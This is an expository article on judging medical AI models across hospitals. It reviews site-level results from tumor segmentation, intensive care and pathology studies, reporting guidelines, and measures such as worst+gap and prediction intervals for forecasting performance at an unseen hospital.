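The Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS) challenge is a competition for models that outline brain tumors on MRI scans. *Towards fair decentralized benchmarking of healthcare AI algorithms* (Zenk, Baid and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 round, which tested 41 models on scans from 2,625 patients at 32 institutions on six continents. The training data included no patients from 24 of those institutions. One part of the challenge dealt with federated learning, but developers trained these 41 models on a central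 collection of scans.

The organizers sent each model to the institutions in a container, a file that holds a program and the software it needs. They first ran each container on a few training scans to check its memory use and running time. The institutions then ran the models on their own patients' scans and returned only the scores, so no scans had to leave the hospital. Setting this up took several weeks of emails and video calls. Five institutions could run only some of the models, mostly because of incompatible hardware, and the ranking left out four of these institutions.

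The main measure was the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the model's outline and the reference outline, divided by the total of the two areas. A score of 1 means the outlines match exactly. Each model had to outline the whole tumor, its core, and the part that lights up after an injection of contrast dye. Another measure was the distance between the edges of the two outlines.

The organizers ranked the models on every patient at an institution, averaged those ranks to get a ranking for the institution, and then averaged over institutions. Every institution counted equally, so the largest ones didn't have more influence on the result. This is a sensible way to choose between models, but it discards the scores, so one model would still rank first at a hospital even if all 41 failed there.

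The organizers compared 41 models, five entered in the 2022 round and 36 from an earlier competition. The official winner was one of the five, but one of the 36 ranked first overall. That model had a median Dice score above 0.9 at most institutions. Human experts outlining the same tumors agree with each other at a Dice score of about 0.83, averaged over the three regions. But the models did noticeably worse at several institutions, usually on the tumor core and the enhancing part. Scores differed much more between institutions than between the leading models at any one institution, so a hospital's own patients and scans mattered more than which of those models it picked.

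The researchers also found specific faults when they examined the weak results. Some models marked bright areas caused by another disease as swelling around the tumor. Others missed small enhancing spots separate from the main tumor, or filled in dead tissue almost at random. The top-ranked model failed on individual patients even at institutions that had supplied training data, so unfamiliar hospitals can't explain all the failures. Zenk and colleagues conclude that current models may need adapting to some institutions before hospitals use them widely. The only model designed to adjust itself to new scans came ninth.

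Some low scores came from faulty reference outlines. One of the organizers inspected the outlines for 1,201 patients from 16 institutions and found major errors in 125 of them, including empty outlines, duplicate scans and blood labeled as tumor. The fifth of patients with the lowest Dice scores had 54.4% of these errors, so about 28% of those patients had a faulty outline, compared with 6% of the rest. Removing the faulty cases didn't change the overall results significantly, but a hospital with a surprisingly low score should check its reference outlines before attributing the score to the model.

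There may also be a bias in the other direction. At many institutions, experts produced the reference outlines by correcting the output of earlier models, which were trained on the same collection of scans as the competing models. If the experts left small mistakes in place, the competing models would score higher for repeating them.

The article shows each institution's average as a color in a heat map, with the numbers in a separate data file. Readers can see which institutions had poor averages, but they can't calculate tau from the article.

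### Intensive care models on four data sources

Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues report enough numbers for that calculation in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*. They combined 334,812 intensive care stays from four public databases: AUMCdb from the Netherlands, HiRID from Switzerland, MIMIC-IV from Boston and eICU, which covers 208 US hospitals. They trained neural networks to predict death, acute kidney injury and sepsis.

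Networks trained on one database usually did worse on the others. The largest fall in AUROC was 0.200 according to the abstract and 0.210 according to the results section. It occurred when the kidney injury model trained on the Dutch data was tested on eICU, even though that model had the highest AUROC of the four kidney injury models on its own database.

The researchers also trained models on three databases at a time and tested them on the fourth. The table gives the AUROCs. The last three rows are not in the paper. They come from applying the random-effects formulas to the printed scores, with sampling errors estimated from the numbers of stays and events.

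| Held-out source | Death | Kidney injury | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb (Netherlands) | 0.819 | 0.856 | 0.742 |
| HiRID (Switzerland) | 0.791 | 0.683 | 0.746 |
| eICU (208 US hospitals) | 0.827 | 0.804 | 0.711 |
| MIMIC-IV (Boston) | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.787 |
| Site average | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Tau (logit scale) | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| 95% prediction interval | 0.72 to 0.89 | 0.32 to 0.97 | 0.57 to 0.87 |

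The averages for death and kidney injury are only 0.02 apart, but tau is almost four times as large for kidney injury. If a hospital required an AUROC of at least 0.75, the estimated chance of falling short would be about 5% for the death model and 31% for the kidney injury model.

These estimates are rough. With four sources, the *t* multiplier is 4.3, so the kidney injury interval extends well below 0.5 and has no practical use. Each score also comes from a different trained network, and one of the four "sites" is a collection of hospitals. The Swiss result accounts for most of the spread in kidney injury scores. A network trained on Swiss data reached 0.826 on the Swiss database, so that database isn't simply a difficult one.

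Networks trained on three databases usually had about the same AUROC as the best network trained on one. This is useful because a developer can't know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital. But the three-database networks often predicted risks that were too high, so a new hospital would still need to recalibrate them.

A model can also keep its score at a new hospital and still do worse than a model trained there. The sepsis network trained on eICU had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 in Boston, but a network trained on the Boston data reached 0.824 in Boston. Rockenschaub and colleagues therefore recommend training a model on the new hospital's data, when there are enough patients, to see what score is achievable there.

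Four sources are too few to show how typical these falls are. *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 355 studies of machine learning models that warn of deterioration in intensive care. Only 39 had tested their model at a hospital outside the training data. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and individual changes ranged from a gain of 0.14 to a loss of 0.32. It fell by more than 0.05 in 38.6% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 9.1%. Nearly 80% of the 39 studies used MIMIC or eICU, so the review covers far fewer different hospitals than models.

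### Mortality predictions in individual US hospitals

Treating eICU as one source hides the differences between its hospitals. In *Generalizability of predictive models for intensive care unit patients*, Johnson, Pollard and Naumann trained a logistic regression model on half of the 46 hospitals with at least 500 eligible stays and tested it separately at each of the others. This design resembles a buyer's situation because every test hospital received the same finished model.

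Cross-validation on the training hospitals gave an AUROC of 0.854. At the test hospitals, AUROC ranged from 0.688 to 0.933. The researchers report that cross-validation was slightly too optimistic about new hospitals, but not by enough to make it impractical. This is reassuring about average performance, but the cross-validation estimate was still far above the 0.688 at the lowest-scoring hospital.

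Some of this range is sampling error. At a hospital with 500 stays and 40 deaths, an AUROC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04, so observed scores between 0.77 and 0.93 would not be unusual. Chance could explain the top of the range, but it explains the score of 0.688 much less convincingly.

Calibration varied too. The ratio of observed to predicted deaths was almost exactly 1 in cross-validation. At the test hospitals it ranged from 0.56 to 1.43, so for every 100 deaths the model predicted, 56 to 143 patients died, depending on the hospital.

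A hospital with a low score might want to build its own model instead. Johnson and colleagues tested this at the largest test hospital by training local models on increasing numbers of its patients. The local model trained on the first few hundred patients had an AUROC of 0.614. With 2,400 patients, the AUROC rose to 0.796, still below the 0.849 of the model from other hospitals. Two other hospitals showed a similar pattern. The Boston sepsis network outperformed the imported one, but it was trained on tens of thousands of stays, more than most hospitals have.

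Singh and colleagues used the same database but trained each model at only one hospital. They took the ten hospitals with the most stays and tested each hospital's model at the other nine. They used 1,631 patients to develop each model and 1,631 for each test. The median AUROC was 0.801, and the middle half of results ran from 0.778 to 0.832. The median calibration slope was 0.853, so the predicted risks were typically too extreme. These AUROCs are lower than the 0.854 from cross-validation over many hospitals. However, the models also had fewer patients and far fewer predictors, so training at a single hospital may not be the only reason.

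When models were moved to another hospital, the median loss in AUROC was 0.018, but it was 0.087 for models trained at one particular hospital. The overall median and interquartile range don't show the worst transfers, so neither is a good indicator of failure.

Results also depend on how large a unit researchers treat as a site. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite earlier work that divided eICU by U.S. region and found that ordinary models generalized well from one region to another. A region's score averages over many hospitals, so a model can do well across regions even if its performance varies widely between individual hospitals.

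### Small multicenter studies

Many studies have only a few small sites. *Development of a nomogram for identifying prevalent medication discrepancy* describes a model that identifies kidney dialysis patients with discrepancies in their medication records. The data came from 328 patients at four centers. The usual statistical correction for overfitting, which resamples the same patients, gave an AUROC of 0.701, but holding out one center at a time gave very different results.

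| Held-out center | Patients | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 0.628 | 0.230 |
| B | 100 | 0.789 | 1.279 |
| C | 70 | 0.462 | 0.059 |
| D | 77 | 0.773 | 1.992 |

At Center C, the model ranked patients no better than chance. The table gives no confidence intervals for the centers, but scaling up the interval for the whole sample suggests standard errors of around 0.06. The difference between B and C is too large for chance to explain. Applying the random-effects formulas with those rough standard errors gives a tau of about 0.6 and a prediction interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.98. The paper reports neither figure. Results from four centers of this size are enough to show that performance varies, but not to predict the result at a fifth.

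The pooled AUROC in this study was 0.601, while the average of the four centers is 0.663. Pooling made the score too low, probably because each center's predictions came from a different model with its own error in baseline risk, and these errors distort comparisons between patients at different centers. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, pooling made the score too high. The site average avoids both distortions.

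A single small hospital can also account for most of the measured variation. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* reports a model with a mean AUROC of 0.82 and an I-squared of 0% for both AUROC and calibration slope. For the overall level of predicted risk, I-squared was 83.4%, mainly because of one hospital in Groningen with few patients. This variation disappeared when the researchers restricted the analysis to three hospitals, leaving out Groningen. Groningen's result could be a fluke, or the model could be badly calibrated there. Excluding the hospital can't show which explanation is right, but data from more of its patients would.

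### Recent imaging results by center

Studies of commercial imaging software often summarize differences between sites with a significance test. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* tested software that detects broken neck bones on CT scans from three sources, including one US and one French teleradiology company. The software found 140 of 155 fractures, a sensitivity of 90.3%. The paper reports no differences in sensitivity between the three sources, because every *p*-value was above 0.05.

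A high *p*-value doesn't show that the sources are alike. If the fractures were evenly divided, each source would have about 52, and the standard error of each sensitivity would be about four percentage points. Two sources would have to differ by more than 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Sensitivities of 95% and 85% could therefore be reported as "no difference", although the share of missed fractures would be three times as high at the second source. The three sensitivities with their confidence intervals are more informative than the test.

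Several recent pathology evaluations measure how strongly foundation models encode the hospital a slide came from. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* introduced one such measure, the *robustness index*. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, and images with similar numbers count as neighbors. The index measures whether an image's neighbors tend to share its tissue or cancer type, or only its hospital. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, they tended to confuse the image with images of other cancer types from the same hospital.

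A later benchmark, PathoROB, applies the index to 28 tissue and cancer types from 34 medical centers, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarizes a study by Kömen and colleagues in which 20 foundation models scored between 0.463 and 0.877, and none was fully robust. Models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Evening out the stains and correcting the models' numerical outputs for hospital differences didn't eliminate the drop in performance between centers.

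Further training can raise the index. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* reports gains of 0.048 to 0.366 across all models tested, and most reached about 0.9. The models that started least robust gained the most.

The index is useful for choosing a foundation model, but it doesn't replace site scores. It averages results across 34 centers and describes the model's internal numbers, not the diagnoses of a finished product. A hospital can't use an index of 0.9 to work out how many cancers the product would miss there. For that, it needs the accuracy at each center and the number of patients tested there.

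### How to present site results

A *forest plot* shows results from a moderate number of hospitals most clearly. Each hospital has its own row, with a dot for its score, a horizontal line for the 95% confidence interval, and the numbers of patients and cases alongside. A vertical line marks the minimum acceptable score. Below the hospitals, one row shows the mean with its confidence interval and another shows the prediction interval.

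In a forest plot of the invented example, Hospital H's whole interval would lie left of the minimum, the confidence interval for the mean would lie right of it, and the prediction interval would cross it. Readers could see at once that the model does well on average, fails at one hospital and might fail at a new one.

Reporting both a confidence interval for the mean and a prediction interval for a new site matters most when the two would lead to different decisions. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* combines external tests of seven models for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Average sensitivity was 0.68, with a confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.83 and a prediction interval of 0.25 to 0.94. At the low end of the prediction interval, a model would miss three-quarters of the women who develop the condition. Part of that range reflects differences between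 the models, though, so the interval for any one of them might be narrower.

A plot of score against size saves space when there are dozens of hospitals. Johnson and colleagues plot each hospital's AUROC against its ratio of observed to predicted deaths, using larger circles for larger hospitals. Readers can see whether the same hospitals do badly on both measures. The plot has no uncertainty intervals, so readers have to guess how far to trust each hospital's results from the size of its circle. The number of deaths would be a better guide than the number of patients.

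Averages for each hospital can also hide failures on individual patients. Zenk and colleagues plot every patient's Dice score as a dot in the institution's row. An institution where all patients score 0.85 then looks different from one where most score 0.95 and a few score near zero, even if the averages are equal.

### Comparing two models site by site

To compare two models at the same hospitals, researchers should subtract one model's score from the other's at each hospital and summarize the differences, so that the difficulty of each site cancels out.

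In their four-source intensive care study, Rockenschaub and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods meant to improve generalization. The table shows the change in AUROC for two of these methods, group DRO and VREx. VREx penalizes differences in loss between the training sources. The paper does not report the means and confidence intervals, which are calculated here from its printed scores.

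| Held-out source | Group DRO, death | VREx, kidney injury |
|---|---|---|
| AUMCdb | +0.004 | −0.054 |
| HiRID | +0.010 | +0.071 |
| eICU | −0.001 | −0.148 |
| MIMIC-IV | +0.015 | −0.089 |
| Mean difference | +0.007 | −0.055 |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.004 to +0.018 | −0.20 to +0.09 |

For group DRO, the standard error of the mean difference is 0.0035 when the scores are paired. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would raise it to 0.013. Even with pairing, four sources are too few to show that group DRO would help at new hospitals, and the likely gain is small.

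VREx produced the largest improvement in the study, on the Swiss data, but did worse on the other three databases. A researcher who had tested it only on the Swiss data would have recommended it. Its mean difference is negative, but the confidence interval is very wide because its effect varies so much by source. A hospital would need to test a method like this on its own patients before adopting it.

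The paper's significance tests compare repeated rounds of cross-validation on the same four databases. They help establish whether a method did better on those databases. Like the repeated runs on Camelyon17-WILDS, they don't measure how the method's benefit would vary across other hospitals.

Differences between finished models can depend on the site too. In *Deep learning models for acute kidney injury prediction*, the deep learning models scored between 0.956 and 0.963 on MIMIC-IV at recognizing kidney injury with no advance warning, so the choice of model hardly mattered. At the other external site, one network scored 0.912 and another 0.818 on the same task. The order can also change with the task. At that second site, one network scored 0.046 higher than another with no advance warning but 0.128 lower when predicting 72 hours ahead. A table of paired differences should therefore have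 a separate column for each task.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

Medical journals use a checklist called TRIPOD for studies of prediction models. The 2015 version has 22 items but doesn't cover data from several hospitals in detail. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (Debray, Collins and colleagues, 2023) explains TRIPOD-Cluster, a separate 19-item checklist for such data. A cluster can be a hospital, a general practice or one of several studies whose data researchers have combined.

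Under TRIPOD-Cluster, researchers should explain how they chose and prepared the data sources, and report how much the model's coefficients and performance varied between clusters, such as hospitals. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 update that covers machine learning, also includes an item on how researchers handled and measured differences between clusters, and refers them to TRIPOD-Cluster for the details. Both are standards for reporting, so a study can follow them fully even if its model fails at half its hospitals.

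Debray and colleagues also call a random split of one dataset a weak and inefficient test. For large datasets, they prefer to hold out each cluster in turn. They object to the word "validation" because it suggests a pass-or-fail verdict, when the purpose is to measure performance.

It is unclear how many studies comply, but many lack the data to do so. Researchers who test a model at only one hospital can't report how its performance varies between hospitals, and 316 of the 355 intensive care studies in the review had no test outside the training hospitals. Debray and colleagues cite another review, of COVID-19 models, in which 79% of published external tests had fewer than 100 patients with the outcome. Dividing so few cases among several hospitals would make each hospital's score very imprecise.

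Calibration is another gap in the published results, even though it often varies the most from one hospital to the next. Of the 39 intensive care studies with an external test, 38 reported AUROC. Rockenschaub and colleagues list other measures as common in those studies, such as sensitivity and accuracy, but no measure of calibration.

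## Which summary best forecasts performance at an unseen site

To test how well a summary forecasts performance, researchers need results from sites they didn't use to compute it, and few medical studies include enough hospitals for that. In *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization*, Hwang, Kang and colleagues (2024) instead created dozens of artificial sites from ordinary image datasets. They summarized each training algorithm's results at a few of the sites, then checked which summary best predicted how the algorithms ranked across all the sites.

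### The worst+gap measure

Hwang and colleagues compared the usual site average with a measure of their own, which they call worst+gap. Both use the errors from leave-one-site-out testing at *N* sites, where error is one minus accuracy:

worst+gap = worst error + (worst error − best error) / (*N* − 2)

For accuracies, the same formula takes the lowest score and subtracts the gap divided by *N* − 2. For the eight invented hospitals, this gives 0.74 − 0.18/6, or 0.71, which happens to be close to 0.70, the lower end of their prediction interval.

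The worst of a few tested sites is probably not the worst site overall, and the spread among the tested sites gives some idea of how much worse others could be. Suppose true errors are spread evenly between a lowest value *a* and a highest value *b*. On average, *N* tested sites divide that range into *N* + 1 equal intervals. The gap between the best and worst tested sites covers *N* − 1 of these intervals, and one more separates the worst tested site from *b*. Adding 1/(*N* − 1) of the gap to the worst tested site's error therefore estimates *b*.

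Hwang and colleagues prove two theorems of this kind. The first assumes that errors are evenly spread, in which case the highest error over all sites is about (*N* + 1)/*N* times the highest tested error, with a margin that grows with *b* − *a*. The second instead assumes that the worst tested error is within (*b* − *a*)/*N* of *b*, and the best within the same distance of *a*. The observed gap then covers at least (*N* − 2)/*N* of the full range, and rearranging this gives the formula above as an upper limit on the worst error at any site.

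Both theorems apply to one fixed model, but leave-one-site-out testing involves *N* different models. To account for this, the researchers also assume that training on one more site never raises the worst error.

These are strong assumptions. With seven sites and evenly spread errors, both closeness conditions hold only about two times in five, and the true worst error exceeds the supposed upper limit about one time in three. The formula also assumes that a worst case exists. If hospitals' accuracies follow a bell curve on the logit scale, there is no worst case, because a large enough population would include hospitals with accuracy arbitrarily close to zero.

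Worst+gap includes the gap to catch models that rely on a shortcut. In an example from Hwang and colleagues, a shortcut has accuracies of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 at three sites, while a sound method gets 0.75 at each. The shortcut has the better worst score, but its worst+gap error is 0.30, compared with 0.25 for the sound method. With five sites covering the same range, however, the shortcut's worst+gap error falls to 0.23, which is better than the sound method's. Testing at more hospitals of the same kind can therefore make a shortcut look safer.

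### Colored digits

The main test used handwritten digits, which the models had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. Hwang and colleagues deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a model that identified every digit correctly from its shape would have an error of 25% at every site. They also colored each digit red or green, and the 101 sites differed only in how often the color disagreed with the label, from never to always. A model that used only color would have an error between 0% and 100%, depending on the site.

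The algorithms trained on 4 to 24 of these sites. Color disagreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time at the majority of the training sites and 10% to 20% of the time at the minority. The researchers trained 14 DomainBed algorithms three times for each of 12 combinations of the number of training sites and the ratio of majority to minority sites. They ranked the algorithms by each measure and compared each ranking with the true one, which was based on each algorithm's worst error over all 101 sites. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings match, and a negative one means they tend to be reversed.

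Worst+gap had a higher correlation than the average in all 12 settings. The difference was largest with five majority sites and one minority site, where the correlation was 0.600 for worst+gap and −0.458 for the average. In that setting, algorithms with better averages tended to have worse worst-case performance.

The average did badly there because it barely distinguishes a model that relies on color alone from one that relies on shape alone, even though the first has a true worst error of 100% and the second 25%. The color model would have a typical error of 15% at the five majority sites and 90% at the sixth, an average of 27.5%. The shape model would average 25%.

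Selecting by worst+gap identified the best algorithm in 25 of 36 runs, compared with 9 for the average. Selecting by the average raised the worst error by as much as 70 percentage points over the best available, while selecting by worst+gap barely raised it. But the best algorithm was always either group DRO or VREx, and it was group DRO in 28 of the 36 runs. Always choosing group DRO would therefore have found the best algorithm more often than either measure, although nobody could have known that beforehand.

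### Corrupted photographs

Hwang and colleagues repeated the test on four more realistic image sets. Two have a planted color clue. They made the other two by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog or noise, to PACS and VLCS, which each have four kinds of picture. With the clean versions, that made 64 sites per dataset, and the algorithms were trained on four or eight of them. The table gives the range of rank correlations with the true order.

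| Test | Worst+gap | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, 12 settings | 0.42 to 0.91 | −0.46 to 0.72 |
| Tinted cats and dogs, 3 settings | 0.25 to 0.64 | −0.55 to 0.22 |
| Objects with a colored line, 3 settings | 0.60 to 0.81 | 0.23 to 0.67 |
| Corrupted PACS, 6 runs | 0.42 to 0.92 | 0.34 to 0.89 |
| Corrupted VLCS, 6 runs | 0.45 to 0.91 | 0.32 to 0.86 |
| Corrupted PACS, one kind of picture missing, 6 runs | 0.27 to 0.64 | 0.12 to 0.45 |

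On the corrupted photographs, worst+gap had the higher correlation in every run, but when the training sites included all four kinds of picture, half of its leads were under 0.05. The smallest lead, 0.617 against 0.613, is about the difference made by swapping two adjacent algorithms in the ranking. Both measures did much worse when the training sites lacked one of the four kinds. On the cats and dogs, worst+gap was least reliable when all five training sites shared the same shortcut, with a correlation that averaged 0.25 and had a standard deviation of 0.40 over three repetitions.

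### Does this apply to hospitals?

The average was at a disadvantage because the target was a worst case, which an estimate of the maximum should track better than a mean does. Hwang and colleagues defend the target as the stated goal of domain generalization, but a ninth hospital needs to know its own likely accuracy, not the lowest accuracy at any hospital in the world. They didn't test which measure best predicts the error at a randomly chosen site.

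The comparison also left out tau and prediction intervals. In the digits example, a model that relied on color would have had a huge spread between sites, which any measure of spread would have detected. The experiments are good evidence against using the average alone, but they don't show that worst+gap is better than a prediction interval. Adding the gap didn't always help, either. On the colored digits, the worst error alone had a slightly higher correlation than worst+gap (0.749 against 0.720). The gap alone did best on the cats and dogs, and worst+gap was clearly ahead only on the objects with a colored line (0.632, against 0.454 for the worst error alone).

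Planted color clues are also much stronger than most differences between hospitals. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) tested artificial shifts like these and found that specialized algorithms clearly beat ordinary training only when the false clue was extreme. In those cases, ordinary training did worse than chance once the clue was reversed. With milder shifts, the algorithms perform about equally well, so their true ranking matters less and is hard to recover from any summary.

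The true ranking of methods may also depend on the site. Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2022), in *On Certifying and Improving Generalization to Unseen Domains*, tested several methods on clean and corrupted versions of PACS pictures and found that a method that beat another on one unseen domain didn't always beat it on others.

### Forecasting from familiar hospitals

Often the only score available comes from the hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) investigated how well accuracy on familiar data predicts accuracy on new data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbor methods to large networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale, which stretches differences near 1 much as the logit scale does.

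On many datasets, the points fell close to a straight line. For 162 models on the FMoW satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in accuracy on new data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. In such cases, the model that does best at familiar hospitals should also do best at the new one.

The line relating models' accuracy on familiar data to their accuracy on new data is useful for choosing between models, but a hospital can't use it to predict accuracy until someone has tested several models there, because the line's position depends on the site. It usually differs from the diagonal, where the two accuracies would be equal.

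Camelyon17-WILDS was one of the exceptions. Networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Neither averaging each network over ten training runs nor pretraining on ordinary photographs removed the variation. Strong data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of the images, reduced it considerably. For tissue slides, then, a high score at the training hospitals is a very weak predictor of the score at a new one.

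### When better familiar scores mean worse new ones

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where improving accuracy on familiar data lowered it on new data. They took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten random seeds and one to ten passes through the data. In nearly all cases, the retrained versions with higher accuracy at the familiar hospitals had lower accuracy at the new one. They trained another set of models with a method that pushes each model to rely on different features. Among these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose along with accuracy at the familiar hospitals, then fell as familiar-hospital accuracy kept rising.

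A simple linear model can explain this. In the model, some features have the same relation to the answer everywhere, while others are shortcuts whose relation to the answer can change. Under the model's assumptions, adding a shortcut lowers the error on familiar data and raises it on new data if that relation changes enough between the two. Adding more patients from the same hospitals won't fix the problem, because the shortcut works for them too.

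Earlier studies could miss the pattern because of the models they compared. The downward trends disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for the full ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Researchers also can't see the trade-off if they discard every model whose familiar score is less than excellent, because those models might do better elsewhere.

They also found inverse patterns, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets, but acknowledge that it's hard to say how common these are. The Camelyon17 trends within each network also cover a narrow range of accuracy at the training hospitals, and some are visible only in enlarged plots. They sensibly advise developers not to rely on one number and to track a model's performance on several datasets. A developer who stops training when accuracy at the training hospitals peaks may keep a version that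 performs worse at other hospitals.

Wrong labels can produce the same reversal. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data rose together on colored digits when few training labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. They also moved in opposite directions on a version of FMoW with a planted clue, unless training stopped before the network had memorized the wrong labels. Hospital labels contain errors too, so a developer who keeps training until the model fits every patient in the training data takes a similar risk.

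Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that benchmarks with a neat upward line lack the harmful changes in shortcuts that they are supposed to test. If they are right, the many upward lines partly reflect how researchers chose their test data, and are weaker evidence about performance at hospitals where a shortcut fails.

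### What a single site's score can hide

A hospital's score is itself an average over patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to tell normal images from abnormal ones, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Over all the test images, the models' accuracy on familiar data and their accuracy on the new images had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then used a computer search to find the images on which the correlation was lowest. On a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, it was −0.60, meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on those images.

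The search results don't seem to be due to chance alone. The researchers selected the images with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. The pattern was weaker but still present when the two groups of models had different architectures. On Camelyon17, the search found negative correlations in subsets containing about a quarter of the images at one hospital and two-fifths at another.

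However, the researchers needed the correct diagnoses to find these subsets, so a hospital couldn't pick out the affected patients in advance. They also tested the subsets on new models but not on new patients. A negative correlation describes only how the models rank, and on the tissue slides every model still did better than chance on the selected images. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint that the upward line "is often" an artifact of aggregation, but in their NeurIPS conference abstract they wrote only that it "can be".

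Even with those limits, the study shows why an accurate forecast of a hospital's overall score isn't enough. A hospital could correctly expect an accuracy of 0.88, choose the model that scored best on familiar data, and still get worse diagnoses for a large group of its patients. In the chest X-ray data, models that improved overall did worse on patients with disorders of the lining of the lungs.

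### Forecasts that need no test sites

Some methods are meant to predict performance at a new hospital without a doctor having to check the diagnoses. They use the hospital's unlabeled data to measure, for example, how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares such methods, found that they fail when groups of test examples differ in a strong false clue, which is the situation a hospital would most want to detect. When the researchers instead divided the PACS pictures by the object shown, which removes the false clue, five methods had average rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 with true performance.

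Distance from the training data isn't a dependable guide either. Mehra and colleagues found that one method's accuracy ranged from 75% to 90% at unseen sites equally far from its training data. They propose calculating the worst loss a model could have on any data within a chosen distance of the training data. Their algorithm shifts the network's internal representation of each training image in the direction that raises the loss, with a penalty that keeps the average shift within the limit. To make distances comparable between networks, it measures them relative to the shift needed to make the network misclassify every image.

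The result is a guarantee for the worst possible data at that distance, and Mehra and colleagues report a large gap between this guarantee and the losses on actual test sites. The guarantee could help a developer compare methods, but it would be far too pessimistic as a forecast for an ordinary hospital.

### A fair contest

The best way to compare summaries is to hide each hospital in turn, compute every summary from the remaining hospitals, and see how well each summary predicts the hidden hospital's result. Hwang and colleagues compared only two main measures, on artificial sites. Leinonen and colleagues hid real sources of ECGs but scored only average performance, not intervals or chances of failure. Neither study therefore shows which summary best predicts performance at a new hospital.

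Researchers must keep the hidden hospital's data out of training. This is simple if every hospital tested the same finished model, but with leave-one-hospital-out scores they have to retrain all the models without that data, as Leinonen and colleagues did. They also have to allow for sampling error in the hidden hospital's result.

Each summary needs a scoring method that suits its purpose:

- **Means.** The score is the average distance between the predicted and actual results.
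- **Prediction intervals.** The researchers count how many hidden results fall inside and also record the width, because an interval from 0 to 1 would never miss.
- **Quantiles.** *Pinball loss* charges more for errors on one side. For a tenth percentile, it is 0.1 times the distance when the hospital does better than the forecast, and 0.9 times the distance when it does worse. In the long run, the true tenth percentile gives the lowest loss. The same method could check whether quantile risk minimization delivers its stated probabilities.
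- **Chances of failure.** The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Lower is better.

The table shows the contest for the eight invented hospitals, with each row's summaries computed from the other seven.

| Hidden hospital | Actual accuracy | Site average | Worst site | Worst+gap | 95% prediction interval | Chance below 0.80 |
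|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.860 | 0.74 | 0.706 | 0.68 to 0.95 | 16% |
| B | 0.90 | 0.863 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 17% |
| C | 0.91 | 0.861 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 17% |
| D | 0.88 | 0.866 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 16% |
| E | 0.86 | 0.869 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 15% |
| F | 0.89 | 0.864 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.66 to 0.96 | 16% |
| G | 0.84 | 0.871 | 0.74 | 0.704 | 0.68 to 0.96 | 14% |
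| H | 0.74 | 0.886 | 0.84 | 0.824 | 0.80 to 0.94 | 3% |

No summary predicted the failure at Hospital H. Worst+gap came closest, at 0.824, but was still above the minimum of 0.80. Adding H's own sampling error lowers the bottom of the prediction interval only to 0.79, so H's result was still clearly outside it. The data from the other seven hospitals contained almost no sign of a result like H's, and a different formula could not have supplied that missing information.

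The site average was the best single guess, off by 0.046 on average, compared with 0.17 for worst+gap. Worst+gap is meant to describe the worst site, so it should be too low for most hospitals. The prediction intervals contained seven of the eight results. Intervals with a true coverage of 95% would still miss at least one result in eight about a third of the time.

As a forecast of the tenth percentile, the lower end of the 80% prediction interval had a pinball loss of 0.021, compared with 0.024 for the worst site and 0.025 for worst+gap. The site average isn't meant to estimate a tenth percentile, but its loss of 0.023 was lower than both of those. Hospital H alone accounts for between 37% and 71% of the total loss, depending on the summary, so one result strongly affects the comparison.

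The forecast chances of failure have an average Brier score of 0.140, which is worse than the 0.125 from always putting the chance at zero. Always forecasting zero appears better because hiding H removes the only failure from the data used to forecast H, while leaving it in the data used to forecast the seven hospitals that passed. The forecast is therefore lowest for the one hospital that failed. The ECG study's estimates had the same problem. With a hundred hospitals, hiding one would hardly change the forecast, and this distortion would almost disappear.

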